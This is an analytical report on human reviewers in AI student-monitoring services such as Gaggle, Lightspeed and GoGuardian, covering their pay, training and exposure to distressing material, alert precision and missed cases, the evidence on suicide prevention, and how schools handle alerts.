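Gaggle has continued to advertise for contractors since the investigation, on somewhat better terms. Durst (2024) reports in *Remote Content Reviewer* that it had raised the pay to $15 an hour. In the advertisement she reproduces, Gaggle also asks for experience in education, crisis management, content review, child advocacy or a related field. In older versions, it asked for less relevant preparation. Gaggle once required applicants to take an online "Pre-Contract Test" and to work at least ten hours a week.

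Gaggle was still recruiting in August 2025, when its *Trust & Safety* (2025) offered temporary contracts for reviewing student activity. *Content Moderator*, an undated Gaggle advertisement for the same work, gives more detail on the terms. Contractors get no benefits or overtime pay, and their hours vary with the workload. They must pass annual criminal background checks, which include the national sex offender registry. Gaggle measures their accuracy and efficiency and regularly shows them the results, but the advertisement no longer states how many items contractors must review per hour. Gaggle may have changed the quota or simply stopped publishing it.

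In the job advertisement *Operations Safety Analyst / Trust & Safety*, Gaggle asks for a relevant degree or experience in a field such as crisis management, child advocacy or content moderation. These analysts are the employees who take over from the contractors. They contact schools, keep records of each incident and check other reviewers' decisions. They can work from home but must have a private workspace. In another copy of the advertisement, Gaggle describes a schedule of four ten-hour days a week, including weekends, and warns that the work is repetitive.

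On its website, Gaggle describes these two groups as one. In its Student Trust and Privacy Center, it describes a review team that includes social workers, educators and therapists, and promises that "Safety team employees" complete rigorous training, including on implicit bias. In April 2025, Gaggle argued that schools need "trained professionals" to review alerts. It doesn't mention in either place that contractors read the items first. A school could reasonably assume that a therapist or social worker reads every flag, but that person may see only what a contractor has passed on.

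Students who sued their school district in August 2025 alleged that Gaggle contractors did the initial review, according to The Budget (2025), the student newspaper at Lawrence High School in Kansas. The Washington Post's *AI safety tool sparks student backlash after flagging art as porn* (2025) described the allegation as outsourcing to "third-party contractors". Gaggle did not reply to the newspaper's request for comment and had not yet responded to the substance of the lawsuit in court.

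Nobody appears to have publicly answered this allegation since then. The district broadly denied the students' claims in December 2025, but the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district acknowledges quiet switch from Gaggle in court documents* mentions no reply about who the reviewers were and does not list Gaggle among the defendants. A judge later ordered the district to pay about $113,000 in legal fees and costs, but that order concerned public records, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district has to pay student plaintiffs $113,000 in attorney fees*.

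Gaggle's advertisements show the company hiring independent contractors to do the first review. They don't show who reviewed the Lawrence students' work, or whether any of the contractors were hired through another company.

### Employees at Smoothwall

Smoothwall's reviewers have more secure jobs. In its March 2026 response to the *Appropriate Monitoring for Schools* checklist, the company said it employs all of them directly and none has a zero-hours contract, under which an employer need not offer any work. All have passed checks by the Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS), which examines the criminal records of people who work with children in the UK. Counsellors and the human resources team support them.

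Smoothwall also stated that its reviewers are "not trained safeguarders per se". It trains them to understand what they are looking at and recognise when a DSL needs to know about it. The company reasons that reviewers don't decide what happens to a pupil and that their role is to filter out false positives for schools.

This description of the job's limits is fair and more candid than most companies give, but it understates how much the reviewers decide, since they set the final severity level. Reviewers need to know what abuse and suicidal thinking can look like in a few lines of text, even if they don't need to know how to run a child protection meeting. Smoothwall does not state in the checklist how long its training lasts or who teaches it.

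### What other companies advertise

Other American companies offer several kinds of contract. The table compares Gaggle's terms with those in Lightspeed Systems' *Student Safety Specialist (Content Reviewer)*, GoGuardian's *Substitute Safety Support Specialist* and Securly's *Content Moderator* (2026).

| Role | Employment | Hourly pay | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaggle contractor | Temporary contract, no benefits | $15 in 2024 | Education, crisis management, content review, child advocacy or similar |
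| Gaggle safety analyst | Full-time, with benefits | Not stated | Crisis management, child advocacy, content moderation or similar, or a relevant degree |
| Lightspeed safety specialist | Part-time | $18–20 | High school diploma; crisis work or similar preferred |
| GoGuardian substitute | Optional shifts when regular staff are away | $19 | Customer support and customer service; school or counselling work preferred |
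| Securly content moderator | Full-time, with benefits | Not stated | Education, psychology or law enforcement |

Lightspeed Systems says in *Who are Lightspeed Safety Specialists?* that every specialist is a full-time employee and receives training in conjunction with the American Foundation for Suicide Prevention. But it has advertised the job as part-time and entry-level, and in another copy of the advertisement as "Part-Time / On-Call". It has also advertised a full-time version at $18 to $22 an hour. The advertisements are undated, so the company's description may have been accurate when it was written, or may be accurate now.

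An older Lightspeed Systems page profiles four members of what the company calls an "in-house, on premise" global team. One, Veselka, had 25 years in law enforcement, including work on an FBI task force on violent crimes against children. Another was a police crisis negotiator, and a third was a teacher with a degree in psychology and mental health. The fourth, who lives in Essex, England, had experience handling sensitive information. A company naturally chooses its most impressive staff for a page like this, and a new recruit might have only a high school diploma. The meaning of "on premise" is also unclear, since Lightspeed's headquarters are in Austin and two of the four live in Dallas and Northern California.

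GoGuardian offers human review as an option with Beacon. Its reviewers phone schools only about "Active Planning" alerts, which flag signs that a student is planning suicide. In a product sheet, GoGuardian (2021) described the reviewers as trained and based in the United States. The company now says they have varied backgrounds and receive training from the American Foundation for Suicide Prevention and from organisations that specialise in crisis call centres and school counselling.

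GoGuardian's advertisement is for substitutes, so it may not reflect what the company asks of its regular reviewers. Substitutes cover absences between 5 a.m. and 8 p.m. Pacific time and may also answer technical support requests. A year in customer service could help someone stay calm and clear on the phone with a frightened principal, but it's less obviously useful for deciding whether an alert warrants a phone call.

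Securly makes the most specific claims about training. It says reviewers on its On-Call service complete 80 hours across 22 modules, including coursework from Stanford University's Trust and Safety program and simulations of urgent cases. It says the team includes psychologists, suicide prevention specialists and people who know online gaming communities. Eighty hours is two working weeks, about as long as the training that confused McElligott at Gaggle, so a school should ask what the modules cover and whether reviewers must pass a test.

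Blocksi gives less detail, but it advertises reviewers who specialise in psychology and social studies, with teams in the United States and Europe. Bark, which O'Daffer and colleagues also counted among the companies with human review, does not seem to publish a comparable description of its reviewers.

The companies also disagree about where reviewers should live. Patterson told Keierleber that Gaggle relied on "U.S.-based, U.S.-cultured reviewers", while Securly accepts applicants in the United States or Britain. Hiring in both countries makes it easier to cover nights, since 2 a.m. in Texas is usually 8 a.m. in London. But a reviewer in London may be less likely to recognise a Texan student's slang or the name of a local gang.

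### SWGfL's charity service

British schools can also buy human review from the charity SWGfL, which started its service with Senso in 2021, according to its *Assisted Monitoring Service* (2024). By 2024, 139 schools and colleges used the service on 152,290 devices, or about 1,100 per institution. Its staff report illegal and terrorist content, among other material, to schools.

The service received 435,439 alerts in 2022, 543,392 in 2023 and 434,694 in the part of 2024 that SWGfL had counted. The 2023 total is about 1,500 a day. If staff spent a minute on each alert, reading them would take about 25 hours a day. At Gaggle's reported pace, it would take 5. SWGfL does not say how many people do the work or whether they open every alert, so we can infer little from the totals about how carefully they read.

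In a more recent description, *Assisted Monitoring Service*, SWGfL adds NetSupport as a second software partner and calls its reviewers "safeguarding specialists". The description gives no details of their qualifications, pay or working hours. As a charity, SWGfL has no shareholders to pay, but it still has to cover its costs, and a school needs the same information from it as from a company.

### What reviewers can see

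Gaggle told the senators that it hides students' details from most reviewers. It said only the top tier of the Safety Team could see a student's name, grade and school, and only when they needed to contact the school. Hetherington told Keierleber that contractors saw only "small snippets of text" without identifying information. Former contractors disagreed, and some said they had seen students' names.

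Both accounts could be true, because a company can hide the name on an account but pupils also write names in their messages. Gaggle's letter to the senators quoted an alert about a student with a knife, and the company had to remove two names from the message before sending it. Blackwell said she could look up a student's earlier flagged items, so the system must have linked each item to a particular student even if it hid the name. A reviewer could learn a great deal about one child this way, and a reviewer who lived nearby might recognise the child.

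Some of what contractors read was very personal. The anonymous contractor said he had expected to help stop school shootings and cyberbullying, but instead read conversations in which students came out to their friends as gay. He was uncomfortable having so much power over students' private conversations "immediately for $10 an hour". Gaggle's keywords still included "gay" and "lesbian" at the time. Hetherington said the two words were there to protect students from harassment, and Gaggle later dropped them.

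Contractors also saw nude photographs that students had taken of themselves. Sexual content and nudity accounted for about 17% of Gaggle's telephone and email alerts in the school year before the investigation. The anonymous contractor worried that a reviewer could save or share the pictures. Patterson said that Gaggle had designed its review screen to try to prevent saving, but he accepted that people who wanted to get around this could. He knew of no data breaches. However, The Washington Post reported that in 2025 journalists from the Seattle Times and the Associated Press were temporarily able to open screenshots of flagged student material that had no password protection.

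When reviewers work from home, it is harder for companies to control who else sees the screen. Gaggle told Keierleber that it couldn't stop contractors from reviewing in public, and that a good work ethic should keep them from doing so. Gaggle requires its employed analysts to have a private workspace but doesn't list this requirement in its advertisements for contractors, although both groups may see nudity.

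Securly argues for keeping people away from images wherever possible. Its software automatically quarantines pictures and videos that contain nudity, which the company says protects students' privacy. But Securly's *Student Safety Analysts*, which invites people to register for future vacancies, describes work with both text and images. The quarantine may keep the most sensitive pictures from analysts, though Securly doesn't explain how it relates to their work.

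### Distressing material and support

Reviewers can spend a whole shift reading about suicide, abuse and violence, and some also see sexual images of children. Lightspeed's advertisement lists child sexual abuse material among the content that specialists analyse. The company says the Texas child protection agency trained three of the four reviewers it profiles on such material. Large technology companies often give this work to separate teams. Microsoft's *Reviewer training* describes specialised teams for severe harms such as child sexual exploitation, whereas Gaggle's contractors saw sexual images of children in between school essays and spam.

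Research on school reviewers is scarce, but there is some on social media content moderators, who do similar work. In a survey published in 2024, Ruth Spence and colleagues found that moderators who were more often exposed to distressing content reported more psychological distress and secondary trauma, though a survey at one point in time can't prove that the content caused the distress. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. School reviewers probably see fewer graphic videos than Facebook's moderators did, but they know that each message comes from a child who might still be helped.

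The anonymous contractor at Gaggle had been in a psychiatric hospital as a teenager, and seeing students go through similar things upset him. One former contractor told Keierleber that he quit after explicit material disturbed him so much that he couldn't sleep.

The support reviewers get has depended largely on whether they are employees or contractors. In 2022, Gaggle's employees had health insurance and could attend group therapy twice a month, while contractors had neither. Patterson accepted that the job could take a toll on employees but played down its effects on contractors, and said the company warned applicants about the content. Much of this difference remains in Gaggle's recent job advertisements, which offer employed analysts an assistance program and insurance that includes mental health resources, but offer contractors no benefits and warn them about graphic content.

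Securly offers its full-time reviewers health insurance and free, unlimited access to mental health resources. GoGuardian refers applicants for its substitute role to a separate page about benefits, so it isn't clear what help an occasional reviewer would get after a distressing shift.

Contractors may also miss the reward of hearing that they helped a student. McElligott was glad to get such news from schools, but at Gaggle only employees contact schools, so a contractor who passes on a suicide note may never find out whether anyone reached the student.

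Poor support could harm pupils as well as reviewers. An exhausted or upset reviewer may skim the messages that most need attention, and a company that keeps losing reviewers keeps replacing them with beginners. A 14-year-old in Minneapolis, whose class assignment about a past suicide attempt Gaggle had flagged, told Keierleber, "Bad labor conditions don't just affect the workers." He was angry that strangers could read his work, but he also felt sorry for them.

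## How much does human review improve the alerts?

Companies that sell human review usually describe its benefit in terms of alert volume. In *Unlocking Student Safety*, Gaggle says its reviewers had sent schools alerts for less than 3% of what the software had flagged so far that school year, 40 times fewer alerts than schools would get from software alone. Jennifer Duer, a product director quoted in Lightspeed Systems' *Lightning Chat Episode 5 Recap*, says Lightspeed's reviewers identify about 5 to 10% of the items left after AI filtering as needing urgent attention.

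These percentages measure different things. Schools that use Gaggle do not see the 97% that reviewers hold back, while schools that use Lightspeed normally get every alert. Lightspeed's reviewers tell schools which alerts to read first but do not reduce the number they receive.

Gaggle's own figures also differ. According to its *2025 Student Safety Report* (2025), people reviewed more than 8.7 million items in the 2024–25 school year, and Gaggle sent districts 482,203 incidents, about 5.5% (one in 18) of the items reviewed. The 3% figure may come from a different period, or Gaggle may have counted flags differently.

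Neither percentage shows that the reviewers chose well. Suppose 10,000 flags include 200 real concerns, and two reviewers each forward 300 flags, a 97% reduction. A skilled reviewer might include 180 of the real concerns, while one who chose at random would include about 6.

The reduction also depends on how much harmless material the software flags. A reviewer who forwarded 188 of the 546,572 detections from the old keyword filter in Lawrence, Kansas, would have cut the volume by 99.97%, mainly because the filter flagged so much that was harmless.

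### Lawrence: two-thirds of alerts were no concern

The district told the Lawrence Journal-World that Gaggle made 408 detections in its first weeks, 188 of which led to alerts. That is a pass-on rate of 46%, far above the rates Gaggle reports, probably because the 408 includes violations such as swearing, which Gaggle recorded without alerting anyone, but leaves out whatever its reviewers dismissed as harmless. If so, the 220 detections that produced no alert were not false alarms that reviewers caught.

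Some false alarms got through human review. On 1 December 2023, an alert about threatening language in a student's email account led to a brief lockdown at Free State High School. Officials decided that nobody had made a threat, but the district said the system had "worked as intended".

A later and larger set of figures comes from an Associated Press analysis of data obtained from the district through a public records request. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports that Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents over ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including more than 200 that came from homework. Precision was therefore a little over one-third, even though Gaggle says its staff review everything before it reaches a district.

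A precision of one-third could still be a big improvement on the software alone. If reviewers in Lawrence passed on 5.5% of flags, as they did nationally, and never dismissed a real concern, only about 2% of the original flags were real and the reviewers raised precision 18-fold. That is the largest improvement possible at that pass rate, because precision can't rise by a larger factor than the volume of flags falls. If reviewers dismissed some real concerns, the original precision was higher and the improvement smaller.

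A "non-issue" here means a school official looked into the alert and found no concern. Officials can be wrong, for instance if a student who wrote something suicidal denies it when called to the office. They can also mistake a false alarm for a real concern. Lawrence officials summoned students from a photography class because Gaggle had apparently detected nudity in their work. Gaggle had already deleted the pictures from the students' Google accounts, so the students could show the alarm was false only because some had kept copies. The district said it later adjusted the settings to reduce false alerts.

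In 2024, Budington asked Kansas' USD 497 for any audits of Gaggle's effectiveness or bias (*Gaggle audits by Kansas' USD 497*). The district had none, and the closest thing it could offer was a summary of how many alerts it had received in each category. Gaggle said that intellectual property concerns prevented it from answering fully, and instead sent a survey of educators and two examples of successful alerts.

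### Vancouver: one pupil in ten

In Vancouver, Washington, nearly 2,200 students, about 10% of the district's enrolment, had a Gaggle alert between October 2023 and October 2024. At the Vancouver School of Arts and Academics, about one in four students did. The Hechinger Report published these figures in its story about a records request, in which the district accidentally gave reporters almost 3,500 unredacted student documents.

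In Vancouver, Gaggle flagged over 1,000 documents for possible suicide risk and almost 800 for violent threats. The reporters found many serious cases and many false alarms, including an essay on the importance of consent, but they did not publish a count of each, so the share of alerts that were correct is unknown.

The 10% is not an error rate either. In a product sheet, GoGuardian cites a statistic that nearly one in five teenagers have seriously considered suicide. A system could therefore flag 10% of a school's teenagers without any false alarms, or it could flag the wrong 10%. The higher rate at the arts school might mean that more of its students are struggling, or that they write more fiction. Bryn Foster, a student there, was called to the principal's office over a short story with a mildly violent scene.

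Officials in Vancouver and Lawrence may also judge the same alert differently. An official in Lawrence might record a false alarm as a non-issue, but Vancouver officials say alerts are warranted even when they turn out to be false alarms. Chele Pierce, a counsellor, said the alerts gave her a chance to meet students she didn't know.

An anonymous counsellor said they received three or four alerts a month and that the district contacted parents immediately in about half the cases. The family often hadn't known anything was wrong. This is good evidence that some alerts identify pupils whom nobody was helping, but it comes from one person and doesn't show how many such pupils the system missed.

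### What happens to the flags that reviewers dismiss?

The district data cover only alerts, so they can't be used to count missed cases. Suppose software produces 100,000 flags in a year and reviewers forward 3% of them as alerts. Suppose also that one-third of those alerts are real concerns, as in Lawrence, and that 0.5% of the dismissed flags were real too.

- Alerts sent: 3% of 100,000 = 3,000
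- Real alerts: one-third of 3,000 = 1,000
- Flags dismissed: 100,000 − 3,000 = 97,000
- Missed cases: 0.5% of 97,000 = 485
- Recall: 1,000 ÷ (1,000 + 485) = 67%

The reviewers were right about 99.5% of the flags they dismissed, but they dismissed so many that the 0.5% they got wrong made up a third of the real concerns. This result depends heavily on a number that schools don't have.

| Share of dismissed flags that were real | Missed cases | Recall | What the schools see |
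|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100% | 3,000 alerts, one-third real |
| 0.1% | 97 | 91% | 3,000 alerts, one-third real |
| 0.5% | 485 | 67% | 3,000 alerts, one-third real |
| 2% | 1,940 | 34% | 3,000 alerts, one-third real |

The last column is the same in every row, so the schools can't tell which row describes them, however carefully they investigate their 3,000 alerts. To find out, somebody has to reread a random sample of the dismissed flags.

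The sample has to be large because real concerns are rare among dismissed flags. If the true share is 0.5%, a sample of 1,000 would contain about 5 real concerns. Allowing for chance, recall could then be anywhere from roughly 47% to 86%. A sample of 10,000 would contain about 50 and narrow the range to between 61% and 74%. At a minute each, reviewing 10,000 items would take 167 hours, or about $2,500 at the $15 an hour that Gaggle offered contractors in 2024. Specialists would cost more, but a company with thousands of school customers could afford them. Gaggle would have to draw its sample promptly because it deletes unclassified material after 30 days.

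This calculation counts messages instead of pupils. The share of troubled pupils the school hears about may be higher than 67%, because a reviewer who dismisses one message from a pupil may pass on another the next day. But the calculation also leaves out everything the software never flagged. Gaggle's software analysed nearly 6.9 billion pieces of content in 2024–25, and people reviewed only about one in 800.

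Smith reports in *School District Seeks Dismissal of Spying Suit* that student journalists in Lawrence found that Gaggle failed to detect test messages about self-harm. Their tests can't show how often Gaggle misses real messages, or whether the software failed to flag the test messages or a reviewer dismissed them, perhaps after recognising them as tests.

*The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* describes a school chatbot whose company has clinical staff check dismissed flags. Software looks for signs of self-harm, abuse or violence in what students write. When it finds one, the chatbot asks the student whether they are at risk of serious harm. If the student says no, a member of the clinical team reads the chat within 24 hours. A monitoring company with 97,000 dismissed flags couldn't have clinicians read all of them, but it could have them read a sample.

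Schools that receive alerts before anyone has reviewed them, as Lightspeed's customers do by default, can also partly check the reviewers' work themselves. A district could record its own verdict on every automatic alert for a term, then check how often Lightspeed's specialists had marked the ones it considered urgent as high or imminent. A Gaggle district can't do this because it never sees what the reviewers rejected.

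### Why people miss rare things

Reviewers will probably miss some cases. In experiments, people miss rare targets much more often than common ones, even when both are equally easy to see. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that Wolfe and colleagues first demonstrated this "low-prevalence effect" by reducing the share of images that contained a target from 50% to 1%. The share of targets people missed rose from 7% to 30%.

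If Lawrence's precision and Gaggle's national pass-on rate are typical, somewhat under 2% of the items that Gaggle's reviewers read are real concerns that they pass on. Unless the reviewers miss a great many other real concerns, the share of real concerns among the items they read is close to the low end of that experiment.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) explains the effect with two measures from signal detection theory. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell targets from everything else, and the criterion is how much evidence the person needs before reporting one. When targets become rare, sensitivity stays about the same, but people adopt a stricter criterion and give up searching sooner.

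The table applies the standard model to the 100,000 flags in the earlier example, of which 1,485 are real. The reviewer's sensitivity (d′) is 2.5 in both columns, and only the criterion changes, from 0 to 0.75.

| | Neutral criterion | Stricter criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts sent | 11,736 | 3,268 |
| Real concerns among them | 1,328 | 1,027 |
| Missed cases | 157 | 458 |
| Precision | 11% | 31% |
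| Recall | 89% | 69% |

The reviewer is no better at recognising a pupil in danger and now misses 301 more real concerns. To the school, though, the reviewer seems much better, because the number of alerts has fallen by nearly three-quarters and precision has almost tripled. A company that judges its reviewers by how few alerts they send, or by how few complaints schools make about false alarms, would reward this change.

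Expertise doesn't seem to stop reviewers from overlooking rare cases. Radiologists and airport security officers show patterns similar to those of untrained volunteers, so hiring clinicians as reviewers might improve sensitivity without reducing this tendency. Working fast probably makes it worse. Caruso and colleagues cite research in which forcing people to wait before responding reduced the effect, whereas a quota of 300 items an hour pushes reviewers to respond quickly.

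These experiments mostly involve finding an object in a picture, which is quite different from judging a short message that software has already flagged. When people classify items one at a time, the effect can even reverse. Without feedback, they may widen a category as examples of it become rarer, so a reviewer who hadn't seen a real threat all morning might start treating ordinary insults as threats. With feedback after each item, people are repeatedly told that there was nothing there, and they become stricter about what they count.

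So the feedback reviewers get, such as the accuracy results that Gaggle shows its contractors, may determine whether they come to dismiss too many flags or too few. In the example above, a contractor who dismissed every flag would be 98.5% accurate, so a simple accuracy score would encourage contractors to dismiss too many. A company could instead report missed cases and false alarms separately, if it checked enough dismissed flags to find the misses.

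Another remedy is to put known examples into the queue. Wolfe's group found that after short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, people were more willing to report targets when they became rare again. But when researchers exaggerated how many cancers people had missed in a mammogram task, the participants became too ready to see cancer. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, a January 2026 study of planted test items, says the effect has been hard to reduce.

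### Deferring to the software's rating

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's judgement without checking it properly. It is a particular risk in a system like Monitor, where the software sets a level first and the reviewer corrects it if necessary. If the software rates "everyone will be better off next week" at level 2, a reviewer who sees that rating may look for reasons to agree with it, even if they might have chosen level 4 from the message alone.

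Caruso and colleagues list computer-aided detection and AI cues among the factors that affect how people search for rare targets. Nobody seems to have published a test of automation bias among school reviewers, so how much it affects them is unclear. Reviewers who mostly see harmless material, such as history essays and pictures of sunsets, presumably learn to distrust the software's flags. But they might still trust a low rating, because it matches what they have come to expect.

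A company could measure how much the software's severity levels influence reviewers by giving two groups the same past alerts and hiding the levels from one group. If the group that saw the levels gave ratings much closer to the software's, the human review would be less independent than it appeared. The company could also show reviewers some deliberately wrong levels and count how often they correct them.

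### Does monitoring reduce suicide?

Even an accurate alert may not help the pupil. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk*, published in 2023 by the American research organisation RAND, is the best-known review of the question. It found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks, and no comprehensive research on how the programs affected suicide prevention. The review included interviews with parents, advocates and school staff, some of whom worried about the lack of oversight and of research on accuracy, as K-12 Dive reported. Interviews can show how schools use monitoring and what people fear about it, but not whether it saves lives.

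RAND's *Schools Let AI Spy on Kids with Hopes of Preventing Suicide* (2024), an essay also published in Time, adds that outsiders struggle to audit the alerts for bias because it isn't clear how and when the AI generates them. Benjamin Boudreaux, who co-wrote the report, told The Hechinger Report that more alerts would not improve suicide prevention in a school without enough counsellors. Vancouver's three-year contract with Gaggle costs $328,036, roughly the cost of one extra counsellor, so the district would need to know whether Gaggle helps students more than that counsellor would.

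*A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends*, an April 2025 preprint, is the main attempt since then to measure the effect on suicide. It compared 65 American counties where schools had used Beacon continuously with 1,236 control counties. Youth suicide rates in the two groups were similar before the pandemic. In 2021 and 2022, the average rate was 26.4% lower in the Beacon counties, and the difference remained significant after the researchers adjusted for region and population.

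The researchers used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in the other. A national rise or fall in suicide affects both groups and largely cancels out, but the method can't remove the effect of other changes that happened only in the Beacon counties. For example, districts that buy suicide-alert software and keep using it may also be more likely to hire counsellors and train teachers. The researchers say that causal conclusions are limited.

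The size of the effect is also a reason for caution. A county's suicide rate includes young people whose schools don't use Beacon. If half of a county's young people were covered, Beacon would have to cut suicide among them by about 53% to lower the county's rate by 26.4%. If only a quarter were covered, even preventing every suicide among them would not lower the rate that much. Lower coverage therefore makes it more likely that something besides Beacon explains the difference.

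The Beacon study can't show what human review contributes because it compared counties with and without the software, and GoGuardian's reviewers were an optional extra. A study of human review would need to compare similar schools that used the same software, some with reviewers and some without.

GoGuardian (2025) acknowledged in a May blog post that the researchers had not drawn causal conclusions. In a press release four months later, GoGuardian (2025) listed the result as part of Beacon's "proven track record of helping save lives".

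### Claims about lives saved

In the same press release, GoGuardian says Beacon has "prevented an estimated 18,623 students from physical harm" since March 2020. According to a footnote, Beacon notified schools about 18,623 students at risk between March 2020 and July 2024. GoGuardian therefore counted every student in an alert as a student it protected. Presumably some of those alerts were false alarms, and some of the students who were at risk would have come to no harm without an alert.

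Gaggle reports that it helped save 1,088 students' lives in 2024–25 but doesn't explain how it counted them. About 9.7 per 100,000 Americans aged 10 to 24 died by suicide in 2024, according to The Jed Foundation's *New CDC Data Show Youth Suicide Rates Are Declining*. At that rate, about 580 of the roughly 6 million students Gaggle covers would have died by suicide in the year, just over half the number the company says it helped save.

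The comparison is rough. Many young Americans are already monitored, so the national rate might be higher without monitoring, but Gaggle's students include young children, who rarely die by suicide. Gaggle has described an earlier total as the number of students who were attempting or planning suicide. If it still counts this way, 1,088 could be a fair tally of very serious alerts, but not of deaths prevented, because most people who plan or attempt suicide do not die by it.

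*Guardian Angel or Big Brother?*, the EdWeek Research Center survey that Gaggle offered as evidence in Lawrence, contains a much larger claim. Educators who used monitoring software estimated that it had prevented a median of one suicide for every 200 enrolled students over two years. At that rate, the software would have prevented 100 suicides in a district of 20,000 students. Based on the 2024 national suicide rate, about four would be expected in a district that size over two years.

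According to Gaggle (2022), the survey covered nearly 1,000 educators, 20% of whom were its customers. Respondents were probably counting alarming situations that ended well, because those are what counsellors remember. Their answers also don't support the case for human review, because 96% of Gaggle users said the software helped protect students from suicide or self-harm, compared with 94% of people who used other products, some of which had no human review.

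GoGuardian also cites Missouri's Neosho district, where it says youth suicide had been 30 times the national average. It says the district went four years without a suicide after adopting Beacon alongside community programs. Neosho had previously averaged two student suicides a year, according to The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides*.

GoGuardian's own comparison makes this evidence weaker than it sounds. If two suicides a year was 30 times the average, a typical district of that size would have one about every 15 years. It would go four years without a suicide about three-quarters of the time, with or without software. The unusual period was the one before, when the rate was so high. Districts are most likely to buy software after such a period, and the rate would probably have fallen anyway. Beacon and the community programs may have helped, but we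 can't separate their effects from each other or from chance using one district.

### Letting AI do the first review

Companies already leave more of the sorting to software. According to Hetherington, more than 41 million Gaggle items needed human review in 2020–21, about 7.5 per student. In 2024–25, reviewers read 8.7 million, or fewer than 1.5 per student. If Gaggle counted the same way in both years, its software now either flags far fewer items or filters out most of what contractors used to read. Much of that material was probably spam and homework, but Gaggle has not published a check of what its software now leaves out.

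In a March 2026 flyer, Gaggle (2026) still promises that its safety team reviews every incident before escalation. It says this "validates our models", but the team can validate only what the software sends it.

GoGuardian puts more emphasis on AI. It says on its Beacon product page that AI filters out irrelevant activity so that counsellors and administrators can spend their time on high-risk situations. In July 2026, it promoted the "ISO 42001-certified AI" behind its Active Planning alerts. ISO 42001 is a standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems, so the certificate doesn't show how many pupils the alerts miss. GoGuardian has not said that AI replaces the reviewers it offers for these alerts, and it doesn't say whether the filter is a large language model.

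A language model used as a first reviewer could read a whole essay in the time a contractor has for a paragraph, and it wouldn't get tired or upset at the end of a shift. It could also check every flag against the pupil's earlier messages. The poor results described earlier came from much older models and are a weak guide to how current ones would do.

The main risk is that a single model could make the same mistake in every district at once, whereas if one contractor misreads a piece of slang, another may get it right an hour later. O'Daffer and colleagues warn that using language models on student data could bring bias against marginalised students, and that automated monitoring may raise more false alarms about Black students. Rare cases would also remain a problem even though a model doesn't get bored, because a company still has to choose how much evidence the model needs before it passes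 on a flag. A strict setting would produce the same reassuring drop in alerts.

The model's place in the review process matters a great deal. If it reads the flags first and people see only those it passes on, it can save time, but it can't find anything the software missed, and every real concern it dismisses is lost. If it instead rereads the flags people have dismissed, it can catch some of their mistakes.

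In the earlier example, reviewers dismissed 97,000 flags, including 485 real concerns. Suppose a model reread all the dismissed flags and sent the 2,000 most worrying to a senior reviewer, including 300 of the 485 real concerns. If the senior reviewer recognised all 300, recall would rise from 67% to 88%. At a minute each, the extra reading would take about 33 hours. These numbers are also invented. A company would still need to check a random sample of the remaining 95,000 flags to estimate whether the model had missed 185 real concerns or many more.

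## What happens once the school has the alert?

When an alert arrives, someone at the school has to work out what the pupil meant and decide whether to speak to them and whether to involve parents, health services or the police. Some schools have written rules for these decisions, and in some places the law determines part of the decision.

### Batavia: the principal judges first

Under the Lightspeed procedure proposed by BPS101, the school district in Batavia, Illinois, staff don't have to act on low and medium alerts, which stay in the dashboard. The principal or another administrator in the building is the first to judge a high alert. If the school context explains the alert, for example because the student was writing an assignment about suicide prevention, the administrator closes it. If the alert suggests an emotional, behavioural or safety problem, the administrator passes it to Student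 Services, the department that arranges support. An alert that meets the criteria for risk of self-harm or violence then enters the district's usual threat assessment process. IT staff maintain the system but don't interpret alerts.

The principal can close a high alert without a second opinion, since the procedure only requires consulting Student Services "if appropriate". Student Services sees only the alerts the principal escalates. A principal who knows the student may recognise a joke that a stranger would miss, but may also dismiss a warning from a student who always seems cheerful.

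Lightspeed may phone about an imminent alert. The principal must immediately find a student who is on campus, while Student Services starts the crisis protocol. The district involves the police, including the officer stationed at the school, only when needed. The procedure has no equivalent instruction for a student at home and relies on the district's general crisis plans.

High alerts that arrive out of hours can wait until the next school day. One that arrives on the Friday evening before a two-week holiday could therefore wait 17 days, even though a Lightspeed specialist has already read it and thought it might be concerning.

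### The DSL in an English school

In an English school, the DSL usually does the work that Batavia divides between the principal and Student Services. If the school uses both Smoothwall Monitor and Smoothwall's web filter, Smoothwall advises staff to check first which product sent the alert email. A reviewer has already read the alerts from Monitor but not those from the filter. A spam email, a page left open from the night before or history homework about weapons can set off a filter alert, so the DSL has to infer what the pupil intended from the pages they visited before and after.

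Smoothwall also says that its human review means schools "won't receive an alert for false positives" from Monitor. This is too strong. A reviewer can remove obvious mistakes, but often only a conversation with the pupil will show whether a message was serious. A DSL who took the promise literally might start that conversation assuming that it was.

Depending on what the pupil says, the DSL might arrange support in school, call the parents or make a referral to children's social care. If a child is in immediate danger, the school has to contact social care or the police straight away. *Keeping children safe in education* also says staff should record concerns and decisions in writing, with their reasons. Suppose a DSL decides that a girl's "I want to disappear" was a song lyric, and three weeks later a teacher mentions that the girl has stopped eating lunch. If the first decision was recorded,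 the DSL can consider both events together. Batavia's procedure calls for documentation that is "factual and concise" but doesn't specifically call for reasons.

### Nights, weekends and holidays

For emergencies, providers use a call tree, an ordered list of people to telephone. Their arrangements differ most when nobody on the list answers.

- Lightspeed Systems uses the call tree only for imminent threats. Its specialist calls the first contact, then the second, and so on to the end of the list, and then contacts the police.
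- Gaggle telephones school officials. In the rare cases when nobody answers, it may ask the police for a welfare check, in which officers visit the student to see if they are safe, according to Bryan and Lurye (2025), in *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’*
- Linewize lets a school add the local police as a contact for times when its own staff are unavailable. The school and the police must first sign a memorandum of understanding.

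The length of the contact list affects how often the police get involved. Suppose each contact has a 40% chance of answering at 2 a.m. With three contacts, the chance that nobody answers is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. With six, it falls to about 5%. This assumes the contacts' chances of answering are independent, which is unlikely during the holidays, when everyone on the list may be away.

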